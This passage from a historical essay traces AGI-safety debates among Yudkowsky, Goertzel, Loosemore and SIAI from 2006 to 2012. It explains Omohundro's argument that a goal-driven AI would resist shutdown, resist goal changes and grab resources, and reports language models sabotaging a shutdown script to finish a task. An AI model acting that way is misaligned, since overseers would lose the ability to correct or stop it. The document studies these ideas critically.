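Yudkowsky answered that this was an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experiments had refuted many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. He had good support from another experiment, in which people choose which sequence of colours to bet on seeing from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Many prefer green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely to appear. Starting from any given roll, the chance is about 0.5 per cent for the longer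 sequence and 0.8 per cent for the shorter. Ambiguous wording cannot explain this mistake. Loosemore admitted that he had picked the wrong sequence himself, because he was hurrying and compared the proportions of red and green. In a further message on 25 August, Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard explanation of the error, which is that people judge by resemblance instead of probability.

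Loosemore argued more broadly that such errors may come from mental shortcuts that people could not think without. Yudkowsky answered that researchers in the field already knew the shortcuts were often useful. Loosemore also said he had discussed these questions at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford and other specialists in human reasoning. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed.

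Yudkowsky was right about the die problem but too sure of his reading of the Linda problem. In 1999 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer had argued that many of the answers to the Linda problem came from a reasonable understanding of the word "probable". A competent cognitive scientist could therefore hold roughly Loosemore's view.

On the evening of 26 August Loosemore reposted his old messages in at least nine parts. In the second part of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), he argued that systems of many simple interacting elements can behave in unexpected ways, including chaotically. In the ninth, sent less than four minutes later, he returned to his dispute about Linda. He presumably wanted readers to judge his arguments as a whole, but the reposts went against the rules, which asked people not to repeat old discussions or waste readers' time.

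Yudkowsky banned Loosemore within days and told subscribers to stop discussing him. On 25 August, Yudkowsky had called Loosemore ignorant but declined to say he was bluffing. Now he accused Loosemore of dishonesty, arguing that a real cognitive scientist would have known this research. That inference is weak, because people forget things in arguments and no scientist knows every part of his field. Loosemore had published on neural networks and dyslexia, and he later taught mathematics and cognitive neuroscience at a college in New York State.

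By Loosemore's account, he was banned shortly after he offered to let an outside expert settle the argument. He said that anyone could propose the expert and that he would accept the verdict. Yudkowsky was one of the two people arguing and also decided the case, though the timing does not prove that he acted to avoid a verdict. One subscriber who thought Yudkowsky was basically right still considered the ban disproportionate. Another, who sided with Loosemore, recalled that the list was quieter for months because people were disgusted, but he could only guess at their reasons. Some may have left because they were tired of the quarrel.

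The messages support a complaint about unfair procedure much better than they support Loosemore's 2012 charge on LessWrong that SIAI was "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's director by then, answered that he had often disagreed with Yudkowsky about fundamental questions, and that Yudkowsky had still suggested him for the job. Muehlhauser had also disputed a claim that LessWrong had put Loosemore's comments in "the trash", which Loosemore had made himself. Readers had voted the comments down, and the site automatically hid any comment that scored below minus three until somebody clicked on it. But Muehlhauser compared Loosemore's claim to the "dishonesty" that had got him banned, and so treated Yudkowsky's 2006 verdict as established fact.

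Other readers pointed out that Loosemore was commenting under a long attack on SIAI by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that LessWrong users had enthusiastically upvoted the post. Loosemore replied that SIAI was polite to Karnofsky because it wanted money he controlled. SIAI's staff may well have had that motive, but most of the voters did not work there.

LessWrong mostly replaced bans by a moderator with votes by members, although members' voting power was uneven. They could cast up to four downvotes for every point of karma, the score they earned from other people's votes. Someone with 9,000 points could cast 36,000 downvotes, while one unpopular critic calculated that he needed another 413 points before he could cast any. This system was fairer than letting one party to a dispute ban the other, but it also penalized critics who started out disagreeing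 with most of the voters. Yudkowsky also kept the power to remove content, and used it on a notorious post in 2010.

Goertzel dealt with the problem partly by running separate lists for AGI and the Singularity, with different moderators. He remembered starting both in 2004, but a subscriber who watched the Loosemore affair said that Goertzel created a new list afterwards and many people moved there. Goertzel's date for the AGI list is certainly wrong, because he argued about safety with Yudkowsky there in 2003. His date for the Singularity list may be wrong too. Having a second list let engineers discuss designs without reading about the end of the world, but it also made it easier for them to treat safety as somebody else's subject. Neither account suggests that Goertzel banned the subject from the AGI list.

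### Investors and donors

The two men also had to please different people. An investor in Novamente needed to believe that Goertzel could build something valuable fairly soon. Venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, so a machine that takes thirty is of little use to them. An investor who gives the project a one per cent chance needs success to pay a hundred times his stake to break even. Goertzel therefore had to show progress along the way, and in 2007 Novamente was promoting AI-controlled pets for virtual worlds such as *Second Life*. The pets, which included a talking parrot, were far from AGI, but customers could see whether they worked.

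SIAI's donors were paying to reduce risk. A donor in 2008 who believed that $1 million would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million would have expected the gift to save 6,700 of the 6.7 billion people then alive, at about $150 each, before counting future generations. If the true reduction was one in a billion, each life would cost about $150,000. Nobody could measure which figure was closer. If the disaster never came, donors would not know whether SIAI had prevented it or whether it would never have happened anyway.

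GiveWell (2011) recorded a conversation that shows how this reasoning influenced one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He conceded that neuroscientists or AGI startups might discover something that made SIAI's work irrelevant, but he thought the chance that it mattered was still "very real", and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wondered whether the whole picture of a bomb was wrong. It is hard to answer his doubt by pointing to the stakes, because people who are mistaken about the danger may pay for work that does nothing about the real one.

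These arrangements rewarded each side for the opinion it already held about whether theory had to come first. But both sides had an interest in people expecting AGI sooner, because someone who expected it in two hundred years, or never, was unlikely to give money to either of them.

These incentives do not show that anybody was insincere. Goertzel could have earned a more reliable living from narrow AI, and Yudkowsky had turned from promoter to critic of AGI before there was much money in it. But the incentives help explain why each man so easily noticed the other's wishful thinking, and why they still worked together.

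### OpenCog and the Singularity Summits

SIAI made Goertzel its director of research in 2007. The next year, SIAI and Novamente provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source project. Novamente also supplied some of its own code as a starting point, and Google paid students to work on the project over the summer. SIAI was also involved in the project's daily work. In *Announce*, Hart invited newcomers to join a mailing list for OpenCog's developers and signed the message as a member of the Singularity Institute.

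OpenCog was an odd project for SIAI to fund. SIAI had kept its own research private and told donors that building AGI should wait for a theory, yet it was now helping to make an AGI design public. Yudkowsky did not expect Goertzel to succeed, which makes the decision less reckless but hardly explains why a charity should fund it. SIAI did gain some standing among programmers and a working relationship with people who might one day build AGI. It could also hope to influence the project from inside.

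SIAI reached a much larger audience through the Singularity Summits. Yudkowsky forwarded the announcement of the first Summit to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006). SIAI organized the event with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, and the press release gave reporters and bloggers the number of a public relations firm. The headline included the word "Singularity", though in 1999 Yudkowsky had imagined announcing the decisive test of an AI without mentioning it. He still thought little of the public discussion. Ten days before the Summit, he told a subscriber that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it" and that he had "larger fish to fry".

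Kurzweil, the main attraction at Stanford, expected machine intelligence to merge with humanity and bring enormous benefits. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also spoke, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought people should refuse to pursue this at all. Hibbard had complained that nobody on the programme favoured regulation. The following year, in 2007, the speakers included James Hughes, the sociologist he had suggested, as well as Goertzel and Voss. At a later Summit, the founders of DeepMind approached Thiel, who helped to pay for the events.

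The speakers at the first Summit shared a stage but did not work together. A week later, Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop in Maryland for people designing systems. *seminal singularity and agi events* (2006), a blog report on both meetings, complained that the participants worked almost entirely alone, had no common vocabulary, especially on the Singularity side, and suffered from "the theoretician's anti-action bias". Summit speakers had half an hour each and a general audience, so they could describe paradise or extinction without giving the previous speaker the detailed answer they would have had to give on SL4.

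The arrangement with Goertzel weakened after 2008, and his title lapsed in 2010. OpenCog had always needed programmers and money to build a machine, whereas SIAI wanted theorists and increasingly looked for them through LessWrong. Tyler Emerson, who had run SIAI when it took Goertzel on, left, and Michael Vassar became president in 2009. Goertzel found other support, including for work in China. The arrangement probably also suffered because OpenCog was a real project with releases and students. SIAI could overlook the disagreement about safety while AGI was mostly talk, but every advance in OpenCog would make it harder for SIAI to explain to donors why they were paying for it.

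### The AGI conferences

Goertzel also wanted AGI to be an ordinary scientific subject. In March 2008 the University of Memphis hosted AGI-08, the first full conference on it. Goertzel organized it with Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the university, and Pei Wang, who had worked at Webmind and now taught at Temple University. An academic publisher printed the papers, so even researchers who would not have told their departments about SL4 could list an AGI-08 paper on their CVs.

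The organizers faced suspicion from two sides. In the introduction to the papers from the 2006 workshop, Wang and Goertzel responded to the usual objections to AGI, including that it was nothing but hype and that it was dangerous. They granted that the field had attracted unrealistic promises, but thought critics should judge particular research by its merits. They treated danger as something AGI shared with other important technologies, and as a reason to be careful rather than to give up the research. This moderate answer suited people trying to found a discipline, but it did not address Yudkowsky's claim that AGI differs from other technologies because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

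That claim did appear at AGI-08. A workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI accompanied the conference, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro contributed a paper called "The Basic AI Drives". The paper opens, "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" Omohundro answered that such a robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully.

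His argument applies even to a robot without anger or ambition. Suppose it cares only about winning at chess, and expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. It then has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. If its owner plans to make it care about draughts instead, it has a reason to resist, because it judges the plan by its current goal and sees that it would win fewer games of chess. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them. Almost any other goal leads to the same behaviour, because staying on, keeping the goal and having more resources help to achieve it. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and said that they would appear unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

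This argument was a great improvement on the selfish AI that Yudkowsky had described to Goertzel in 2003, because it doesn't require a programmer to make the mistake of building a selfish machine. It still assumes a machine that plans ahead in the real world and applies a goal consistently. An ordinary chess program evaluates only positions on the board, so its off switch plays no part in its calculations. Loosemore's objection to utility functions also applies, since a mind governed by many weak and competing motives might not pursue any of them so relentlessly. The paper shows why some designs would be dangerous, but leaves open how many designs are like that. Language models have since provided some evidence for the argument. In 2025 the safety organization Palisade Research found that several of them would sometimes sabotage a script that was about to shut them down, so that they could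 finish a task.

In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) worried about nearly the opposite problem, "goal drift", in which an AI rewrites its code many times and its goals change by accident. An AI may try to keep its goal, as Omohundro argued, and still fail. If each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Goertzel said that he had not solved the problem, only found new ways to think about it and state it formally. He had raised a similar worry with Yudkowsky in 2001.

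The conferences also gave Loosemore a place to argue his views. An admirer remembered a talk, probably at AGI-09 in Virginia the following March, in which the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that a safe AI needed goals written in formal logic, so that people could predict and control what it did. Much of the audience shook their heads, and Loosemore stood up and, with Vassar present, told Bringsjord at length why it would not work. The people building AGI were evidently willing to argue about safety, but many thought the mathematical approach SIAI favoured belonged to an earlier period of AI.

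### Two surveys of expert opinion

At AGI-09, Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, worked with Goertzel and Goertzel's father Ted, a sociologist, to survey the participants about their expectations. Twenty-one people answered. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. Seventeen were doing AI research.

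Respondents to the survey estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, and when it would finish third grade, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass humans. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Language models were fooling judges in short versions of the test by 2025. When respondents imagined enormous extra funding, they gave dates only a few years earlier, a smaller change than Goertzel's appeals for money would suggest.

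Respondents also estimated how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a company seeking profit. Four people put the probability below 20 per cent in all three cases, and another four put it above 60 per cent in all three. The rest were in between or thought it depended on the builder, though they disagreed about which builder was worst. Some feared the AI itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

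With so few respondents, each person is nearly 5 per cent of the sample. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about AGI, so their dates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Their answers about harm are more informative, because people who wanted to build AGI had reason to play down the danger. At least four respondents thought disaster more likely than not, yet worked in or close to the field. The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that boosters and worriers were separate groups, and against the claim that only outsiders were afraid.

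Two weeks before AGI-09, a more eminent group had discussed the same subject at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up the group with Bart Selman of Cornell as a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng, but none of the regular writers from the mailing lists.

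The panel doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, that a Singularity was coming, or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. It thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on these extreme outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, such as crime, privacy and who is liable when a machine does harm. It suggested that AI researchers explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists were comfortable. But it also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely one was.

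The panel's interim report gave only brief reasons for its conclusions, so its advice to reassure people looks premature. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion properly, it was early to tell the public that one was improbable. Like More and Bailey in their replies to Joy, the members also had an interest in preventing alarm, which could lead to restrictions. AI researchers also remembered that earlier exaggeration had cost the field its funding. Their scepticism may still have been reasonable on the evidence of 2009, when the best programs could barely recognize everyday objects in photographs.

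The field's own scientific society had now discussed SIAI's subject, which gave it a kind of recognition that the Summits could not. The meeting did less to calm the public, and in July the *New York Times* reported on the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

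## 2010 to 2012: the argument over the "Scary Idea"

The Asilomar panel wanted AI researchers to reassure the public, but in October 2010 Goertzel found that he could not reassure the readers of his own blog. He had just finished a 900-page book on how to build a human-level machine, and in a post about funding Goertzel (2010) estimated the cost of trying to build one. He wanted 33 people at about $130,000 a year each, with hardware and an office, for five years. The total was $25 million in the United States, or as little as $10 million in a cheaper country. The money would pay for an "AGI toddler", a program that controlled a robot or a virtual body and could handle an instruction like "Build me something surprising out of blocks."

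A few comments were about programming, including one from a former contributor who thought OpenCog did nothing. Many of the rest were about extinction. One anonymous reader was "actually quite glad" that Goertzel lacked the money, since nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI. An anonymous commenter warned him that people had to get AGI "exactly right for the very first time", and later hoped he would change his mind or fail. The commenter apologised, explaining that "humanity's existence just appears a bit more important" than Goertzel's life's work.

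A reader called nick012000 argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9 per cent sure that his machine would be safe, going ahead would be "the moral equivalent of committing the Holocaust", because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing six billion people is equivalent, on average, to killing six million. Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, replied that about 50 million people die every year, and that an AI able to prevent half of those deaths would still save more people than it killed, on average. Goertzel objected that nick012000 had treated a small probability as a certainty.

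The two calculations can be compared directly. If AGI would save 25 million lives a year, a delay of about three months would lead to six million deaths. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should therefore accept a three-month delay to eliminate it, but not a year-long one. At one in ten, the expected deaths rise to 600 million, and the break-even delay is 24 years. The answer depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate. Both men also counted only people already alive, and anyone who cares about later generations should be willing to wait much longer.

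Goertzel kept asking his critics for their argument. One of them pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky claimed that human value is fragile, and explained that the full defence drew on three-quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarise. Goertzel could see no argument there, only the claim repeated and a promise of a defence. One reader who had been coming round to SIAI's view said that these replies had prompted some more critical thinking, and a long-time SIAI supporter changed sides. Another reader asked Goertzel to answer SIAI's main theses properly.

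### The four premises

He did so on 29 October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that people who work towards advanced AGI are "highly likely" to wipe out humanity unless they have a "provably non-dangerous" design. He accepted that AGI could kill everybody in the worst case, but disputed the words "highly likely" and "provably".

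He was also annoyed. He wrote that many people, including himself, have radical ideas that their colleagues reject, but that his own did not involve telling whole research fields that they would kill everyone if they succeeded. He made clear that the commenters on his blog did not work for SIAI. They were, however, repeating less tactfully what Yudkowsky had written about Novamente in 2005.

Goertzel had never found the argument written down, so he put it together from years of conversation and reading. The first of its four premises is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe. He had given a better answer in the comments on his earlier post, where he said that nobody planned to pick a mind at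 random. He meant to design one with human welfare in view and then teach it.

Goertzel was right that builders would not pick a mind at random. But SL4 subscribers had seen a stronger version of the worry in 2006, when Yudkowsky explained to Hibbard that a machine can fit everything its teachers show it and still have learned the wrong goal. A builder's good intentions narrow the range of minds he might end up with, but he can't tell from them which one he has.

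The next premise is that human value is complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon stop respecting the real ones. Goertzel denied this outright. Human values have changed throughout history and differ between cultures, and he considered them "fairly robust". He had told his commenters that if part of the value system disappeared, the rest would grow something related in its place.

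Goertzel and Yudkowsky were talking about different things. Yudkowsky asked in his essay what happens if an AI's builder leaves out a value. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Goertzel's evidence came from humans, who all inherit much the same brain, so a value that one generation neglects can return in the next. A machine doesn't inherit that brain, so it has no such way to recover a missing value. In a LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay, one reader compared the robustness of human values to that of a mountain, which can withstand the weather but would not survive falling into the sun.

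SIAI's supporters thought a hard takeoff was fairly likely once AGI reached a certain level. Goertzel considered it possible but said he could not estimate the odds. He expected a gradual path, and was much more confident that a takeoff was very unlikely until some machine had "very obviously" shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person.

The last premise is that a hard takeoff will almost certainly go badly unless the AI has a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong view on this. He thought the probability of a bad outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify through experiments over the coming years and decades.

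So Goertzel rejected the fragility of value and the danger of a sudden early takeoff. He left open whether most possible minds would be indifferent to people, whether a takeoff would come eventually, and whether people would survive it. Someone equally uncertain might give even odds to a hard takeoff and, if one happened, even odds to its going wrong, which makes a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Goertzel might well have refused to turn ignorance into numbers. But anyone who accepted these numbers would have to call AGI the most dangerous project ever undertaken, while also calling the Scary Idea false as he defined it, because 25 per cent is not "highly likely".

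### From "not shown likely" to "go ahead"

Goertzel anticipated the question of what to do if the Scary Idea were true, and answered that showing something to be possible is very different from "having an argument that it's likely". This is a good reply to people who say that disaster is likely, but it does not justify building anything, because a builder needs some grounds for thinking that the danger is small, or at least that the next step is safe.

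He did have grounds of the second kind. He wanted to make simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video-game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study their ethics along with their thinking and work towards a theory from the results. This plan is reasonable if no such system can suddenly turn into a superintelligence. In the comments on his funding post, he called such a leap "fantastically unlikely" and said it seemed plausible only to people who did not work on practical AGI. This appeal to experience was hardly more of an argument than the ones he was complaining about, but his prediction has held up well so far. Later language models improved over several years and many releases, and researchers could study each one before the next arrived.

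The last step of the plan is the weakest. Once researchers had their theory, humanity would decide "collectively" whether to build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technology. Yet in the same essay Goertzel insisted that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or Bill Joy wrote. It is hard to see why people who could not stop in 2010, when there was nothing to sell, would find it easier once toddler-level AGIs worked and companies were making money from them. OpenCog was also open source, so anyone who disliked the collective decision could copy the code and keep developing it.

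Goertzel saw part of this. He said he was far more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff, and he admitted that such people might hurriedly build a superhuman AGI "that then does bad things of its own volition". One LessWrong reader asked whether this was different from the Scary Idea. Another commenter said it was, and compared it to the difference between a government using nuclear weapons and a nuclear reaction setting fire to the atmosphere. Guards and treaties may help against misuse, but the only protection against igniting the atmosphere is never to start the reaction. The distinction is sound, but a machine that does harm of its own volition is a danger of the second kind.

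He made a stronger case against the demand for proof. A proof applies to a mathematical computer, while a real one obeys laws of physics that scientists keep revising. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday word like "safety" into an exact goal for the proof to be about. And he strongly suspected that any system able to think well on a limited computer would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design of his own, called GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build. (He also mentioned aliens who might be waiting to eat humanity once its IQ reached 333, which no proof could rule out.)

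The point about physics applies to a stricter standard than the one Yudkowsky set in 2005, which let builders assume that their chips worked as designed. The difficulty of stating the goal is more serious, and SIAI had not solved it. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that if proof is impossible, that is at least as much a reason not to build as a reason not to wait for the proof. Another commenter thought that a complete proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself, and saw a wide range of options between demanding one and publishing everything without precautions. Goertzel and Pitt took a position in that range in 2012, rejecting both "throttling AGI development" and plunging ahead recklessly.

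Goertzel ended by arguing that delaying AGI would do harm. He said AGI could cure diseases, extend life and protect people from other dangerous technologies, which he suspected unaided human minds could not manage. He told the commenter who had accused him of planning a Holocaust that anyone who held back beneficial AGI over speculative worries was "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in his plan for the Singularity, and More had used it against Joy in 2000.

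This argument works only against a general ban. If AGI was nearly inevitable, as Goertzel also claimed, then somebody else would deliver the cures soon after he would have, and his grandmother would lose very little if he alone stopped. By the same logic, he would add little danger by continuing. He could argue that his project mattered a great deal or that the race would go on without him, but each argument weakens the other.

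### What SIAI's defenders could point to

Someone in the LessWrong thread should have been able to produce the missing argument. One reader thought it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct it, because his version matched what people on the site had been saying. Another replied that a single link would refute him, and that if SIAI had no such link, it should write something immediately.

The best candidate for the written argument Goertzel wanted was Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One reader went through its 44 pages and found little like that argument. The most exact claim the reader found about the speed of takeoff was Yudkowsky's opinion that sharp jumps in intelligence were "the dominant probability". Others recommended a two-page paper by Kaj Sotala on how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity, but someone explained that it covered only the premise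 about takeoff. By Halloween, the reader who had searched the chapter concluded that the document Goertzel wanted did not exist.

That seems right. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had published real arguments that AGI would be dangerous, and a patient reader could assemble a case from them, but nobody had published a case that disaster was "highly likely". Goertzel also listed Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom as serious thinkers who knew SIAI's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. When a reader asked for evidence of Bostrom's view, others could offer only a paper in which he urged caution, as Goertzel also did.

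Several commenters thought the case for caution did not require disaster to be "highly likely". One of them gave continued AI research a value of 1 if it went well and minus one million if it ended humanity. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the expected value is about minus 9,999. Somebody who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is right still gets about minus 99. A critic replied, "Ah, Pascal's wager", meaning the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. A defender answered that the comparison failed because 1 per cent chances come up fairly often. The result depended on which numbers each person chose, and they disagreed widely. The critic thought 1 per cent was at least a hundred times too high, while someone else thought minus one million was at least a thousand times too small.

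The calculation also set the value of stopping at exactly zero, as though nothing could go wrong while the careful people waited. Other readers noticed this, and one wrote that caution makes a team's AI more likely to be Friendly but less likely to be the first, so that too little rigour leads to disaster and too much lets a careless rival finish earlier. Legg had made nearly the same point in 2008. Another reader was alarmed to learn that some people might care more about being first than about lowering the risk of extinction, and admitted never having thought of it.

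The readers who knew most about software argued over testing. Programs usually fail in situations their programmers have not tried, so an AI that nobody has tested for safety will probably have mistakes in "the 'not killing us all' parts". But testing a complete AI that can improve itself means running it, which may cause the disaster, and testing its parts separately will not reveal how they behave together. A sceptic thought it was a fallacy to assume that people clever enough to build such a machine could not also contain it, and nobody settled the question. Goertzel would have answered that an AI with a toddler's abilities is safe to run, so the dispute again depended on how suddenly AI might improve.

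Hanson commented in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* that he, like Goertzel, was not "big on friendly AI", but for different reasons. He doubted that "one unnoticed machine in a basement" could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought it very unlikely that its makers would have restrained it with a provably Friendly design, and even less likely that a small, secretive team would manage it. This challenged SIAI's plan more directly than anything in Goertzel's essay, since someone could accept the Scary Idea in full and still think that SIAI was the wrong response to it.

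Yet Hanson accepted much of what frightened SIAI. He expected machines to make the world economy grow suddenly and very fast, and he thought competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values differed from ours and who did things we would dislike. In this sense, he wrote, he saw a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely. He found this tolerable because our values have moved away from those of our ancestors, and he thought a world government strong enough to prevent it would be worse. Evidence about AI could not have resolved this part of the disagreement, just as it could not have reconciled More with Joy.

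### "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?"

The longest complaint in the LessWrong thread came from XiXiDu, an SIAI donor who had drawn the site's attention to Goertzel's essay. XiXiDu, who described himself as having no formal education beyond primary school, asked where the formulas and outside research were and how SIAI had arrived at its probabilities. He said that if a stranger told him a particle collider was likely to destroy the universe, he would want to hear from physicists unconnected to the stranger. SIAI's evidence, he wrote, was not strong enough to justify giving people nightmares, asking them for most of their money or leaving "holocaust comparisons on the blogs of AI researchers".

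XiXiDu had raised the same doubts in August, in a LessWrong post called "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" He was still asking in October, and the answers he received show why. One reader told him that the reader and SIAI could rationally believe the Scary Idea without having to make him understand it. This is true, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to donate. XiXiDu said he was attacking SIAI for its own good, because better-known critics would one day tear it to pieces if it could not answer him.

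Another LessWrong post that August, "Existential Risk and Public Relations" by multifoliaterose, argued that people who hear an incredible claim from someone they distrust become less willing to think about the whole subject. A person who seems arrogant when warning about extinction may therefore make extinction more likely, even if everything he says is correct. The post's main example was Yudkowsky, who often described his own importance in terms that outsiders found off-putting. In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note saying that he had formed a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI, although he still considered the concerns legitimate.

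The argument is plausible, and Goertzel's blog gives it a little support. The people who hoped he would fail were trying to protect humanity, and they annoyed him into writing the best-known criticism of their position. But the readers who changed their minds on the blog cited Goertzel's answers, not the commenters' rudeness. SIAI's failure to provide an argument probably hurt it more than its tone did.

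Both August posts followed an episode that had made the group look strange even to some of its friends. In July a LessWrong member speculated that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky thought reading about this idea could harm people. He deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the site.

One reader defended Yudkowsky, saying that discussing the idea did no good and might do some harm. The reader added that Yudkowsky censored less than most bloggers and that anyone could still talk about the idea elsewhere. XiXiDu thought Yudkowsky should have shown that the idea was wrong, which would have helped anybody it had already frightened. XiXiDu also quoted what he said was a line by Yudkowsky from the deleted discussion: "I know more than you do, no really I do, and SHUT UP." Critics objected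 that a group that hid its discussions from an imaginary machine would seem paranoid to everyone else.

Some information is too dangerous to publish, and an editor who believes that a post will hurt his readers has a reason to remove it. But the deletion failed to protect readers, because the mystery attracted far more of them than the post would have had. LessWrong did not lift the ban until 2015. The deletion also came at a bad time for an organization whose critics were already complaining about arguments they could not see. Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel in 2003 to trust a theory he had not written down, and in 2010 Goertzel was mocking commenters whose "guru has a secret argument". To an outsider, an idea that Yudkowsky hid for safety looked much like an argument he had never written.

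### The 2012 dialogue

Muehlhauser joined SIAI in September 2011 and soon became its director. From January to May 2012 he debated Goertzel in writing and published the exchange on LessWrong. The two agreed about a great deal. Both expected AGI this century and thought it would transform the world completely. They considered it a potential existential risk that could also be "the best thing that ever happens to us", and thought a good outcome would take careful effort.

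When Muehlhauser then asked about the 2010 essay, Goertzel confirmed that he still rejected the Scary Idea. He said that after the essay appeared, SIAI's Michael Anissimov had promised him a systematic argument for the idea but never delivered it. He also described a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of SIAI gave in 2010 to a class he taught with his father at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she talked about minds picked at random. When he said this was irrelevant, she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that people should be careful. He said he had had the same conversation with at least five other people from SIAI's circle, including Yudkowsky.

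Ben Goertzel wanted SIAI to publicly either repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He would accept a careful philosophical paper, like the one David Chalmers had recently written on the Singularity, and did not insist on mathematics. He said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

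Muehlhauser gave him most of what he asked for. He shared the complaint, and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute", but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up the arguments for the Scary Idea, or for "whatever I end up believing", once he had worked through them. SIAI had been telling donors since 2004 that nobody should build AGI before the theory was ready, so this was a large admission for its director.

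His admission concerned SIAI's publications, and he did not say that the idea was false. A reader objected under the dialogue that the argument was "simple and direct" and wrote it out in a few lines. According to the reader, a hard takeoff will make the AI all-powerful, its goals will then become fixed, and anything missing from them will be lost for good. This version is close to Goertzel's 2010 reconstruction and still offers no support for any of the steps.

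The two men made less progress on whether a superintelligence could have a foolish goal. Goertzel imagined one whose goal was to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought this goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and that a highly intelligent machine would be very unlikely to end up with it. Muehlhauser did not know what this meant. Both had defined intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever the goals were, and Muehlhauser relied on Omohundro's argument that a machine will protect the goal it has. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's drives would arise only among separate AIs competing for resources. He misread the argument, because Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even if it were the only robot in the world.

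Goertzel's more interesting reply was that working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computing, so a real mind would do much of its thinking in other ways, and its goals might shift as it dealt with the world. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he turned this into an "Interdependency Thesis", the claim that a machine's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He contrasted it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Goertzel asked how likely such combinations were in practice, not whether they were possible in principle. This is a fair question that Bostrom's thesis does not answer.

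Goertzel's own answer is not very reassuring, though. In 2008 he had worried that an AI's goals would drift as it rewrote itself, but now he was relying on that drift to protect people from bad goals. The same process that led a machine to abandon a Mickey Mouse goal could also lead it to abandon the kindness its teachers gave it. He needed a reason to think that goals would drift towards human welfare, and he offered only an appeal to the Cosmos.

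A reader suggested that the two sides had different machines in mind. People on LessWrong pictured a program that followed its instructions literally, while Goertzel pictured something more like a person, which could be brought up well. That difference explains much of the dialogue, including why each man found the other's examples so unconvincing.

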